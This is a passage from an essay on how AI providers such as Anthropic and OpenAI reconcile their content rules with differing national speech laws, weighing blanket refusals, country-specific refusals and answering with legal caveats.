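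Anthropic's policy requires users to obey the law of their own jurisdiction, so in that respect it varies from place to place. But its ban on hateful behaviour applies everywhere, as does OpenAI's ban on hateful content.

A provider could comply with speech laws everywhere by refusing every request that any country forbids. If 50 countries each forbade 1% of all requests and their choices were unrelated, the provider would refuse 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, of requests. Real laws overlap, so the true figure would be much lower, but the provider would still have to refuse insults to the Turkish president and text that harms China's image. Applying the most permissive law everywhere is no better, because American law would give the provider almost no legal reason to refuse a leaflet meant for Germany.

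Adapting refusals to each country avoids both results but makes political pressure easier to apply. Once a provider can block Holocaust denial specifically for Germany, another government can demand that it block criticism of its ministers. Anthropic forbids its customers to use its models to identify content for a government to censor, though it reserves the right to adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. That rule covers what customers do with Claude, so it would not stop a state from demanding that Claude itself refuse certain questions. A company with staff or revenue in that state may find the demand hard to resist.

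The difficulty is smaller for factual questions. A student who asks what Zyklon B was for should get the same truthful answer in Berlin and in Boston, and the answer breaks neither country's law. Varying the response by country makes more sense for texts that users want to publish, such as a harsh satire of a religion that is lawful in one country and possibly criminal in another. A provider usually knows roughly where an account is but not where the satire will appear. Its chatbot could write the satire instead of refusing, and mention that publishing it in certain countries may be an offence. The user, who knows the intended audience, could then decide whether to publish it.
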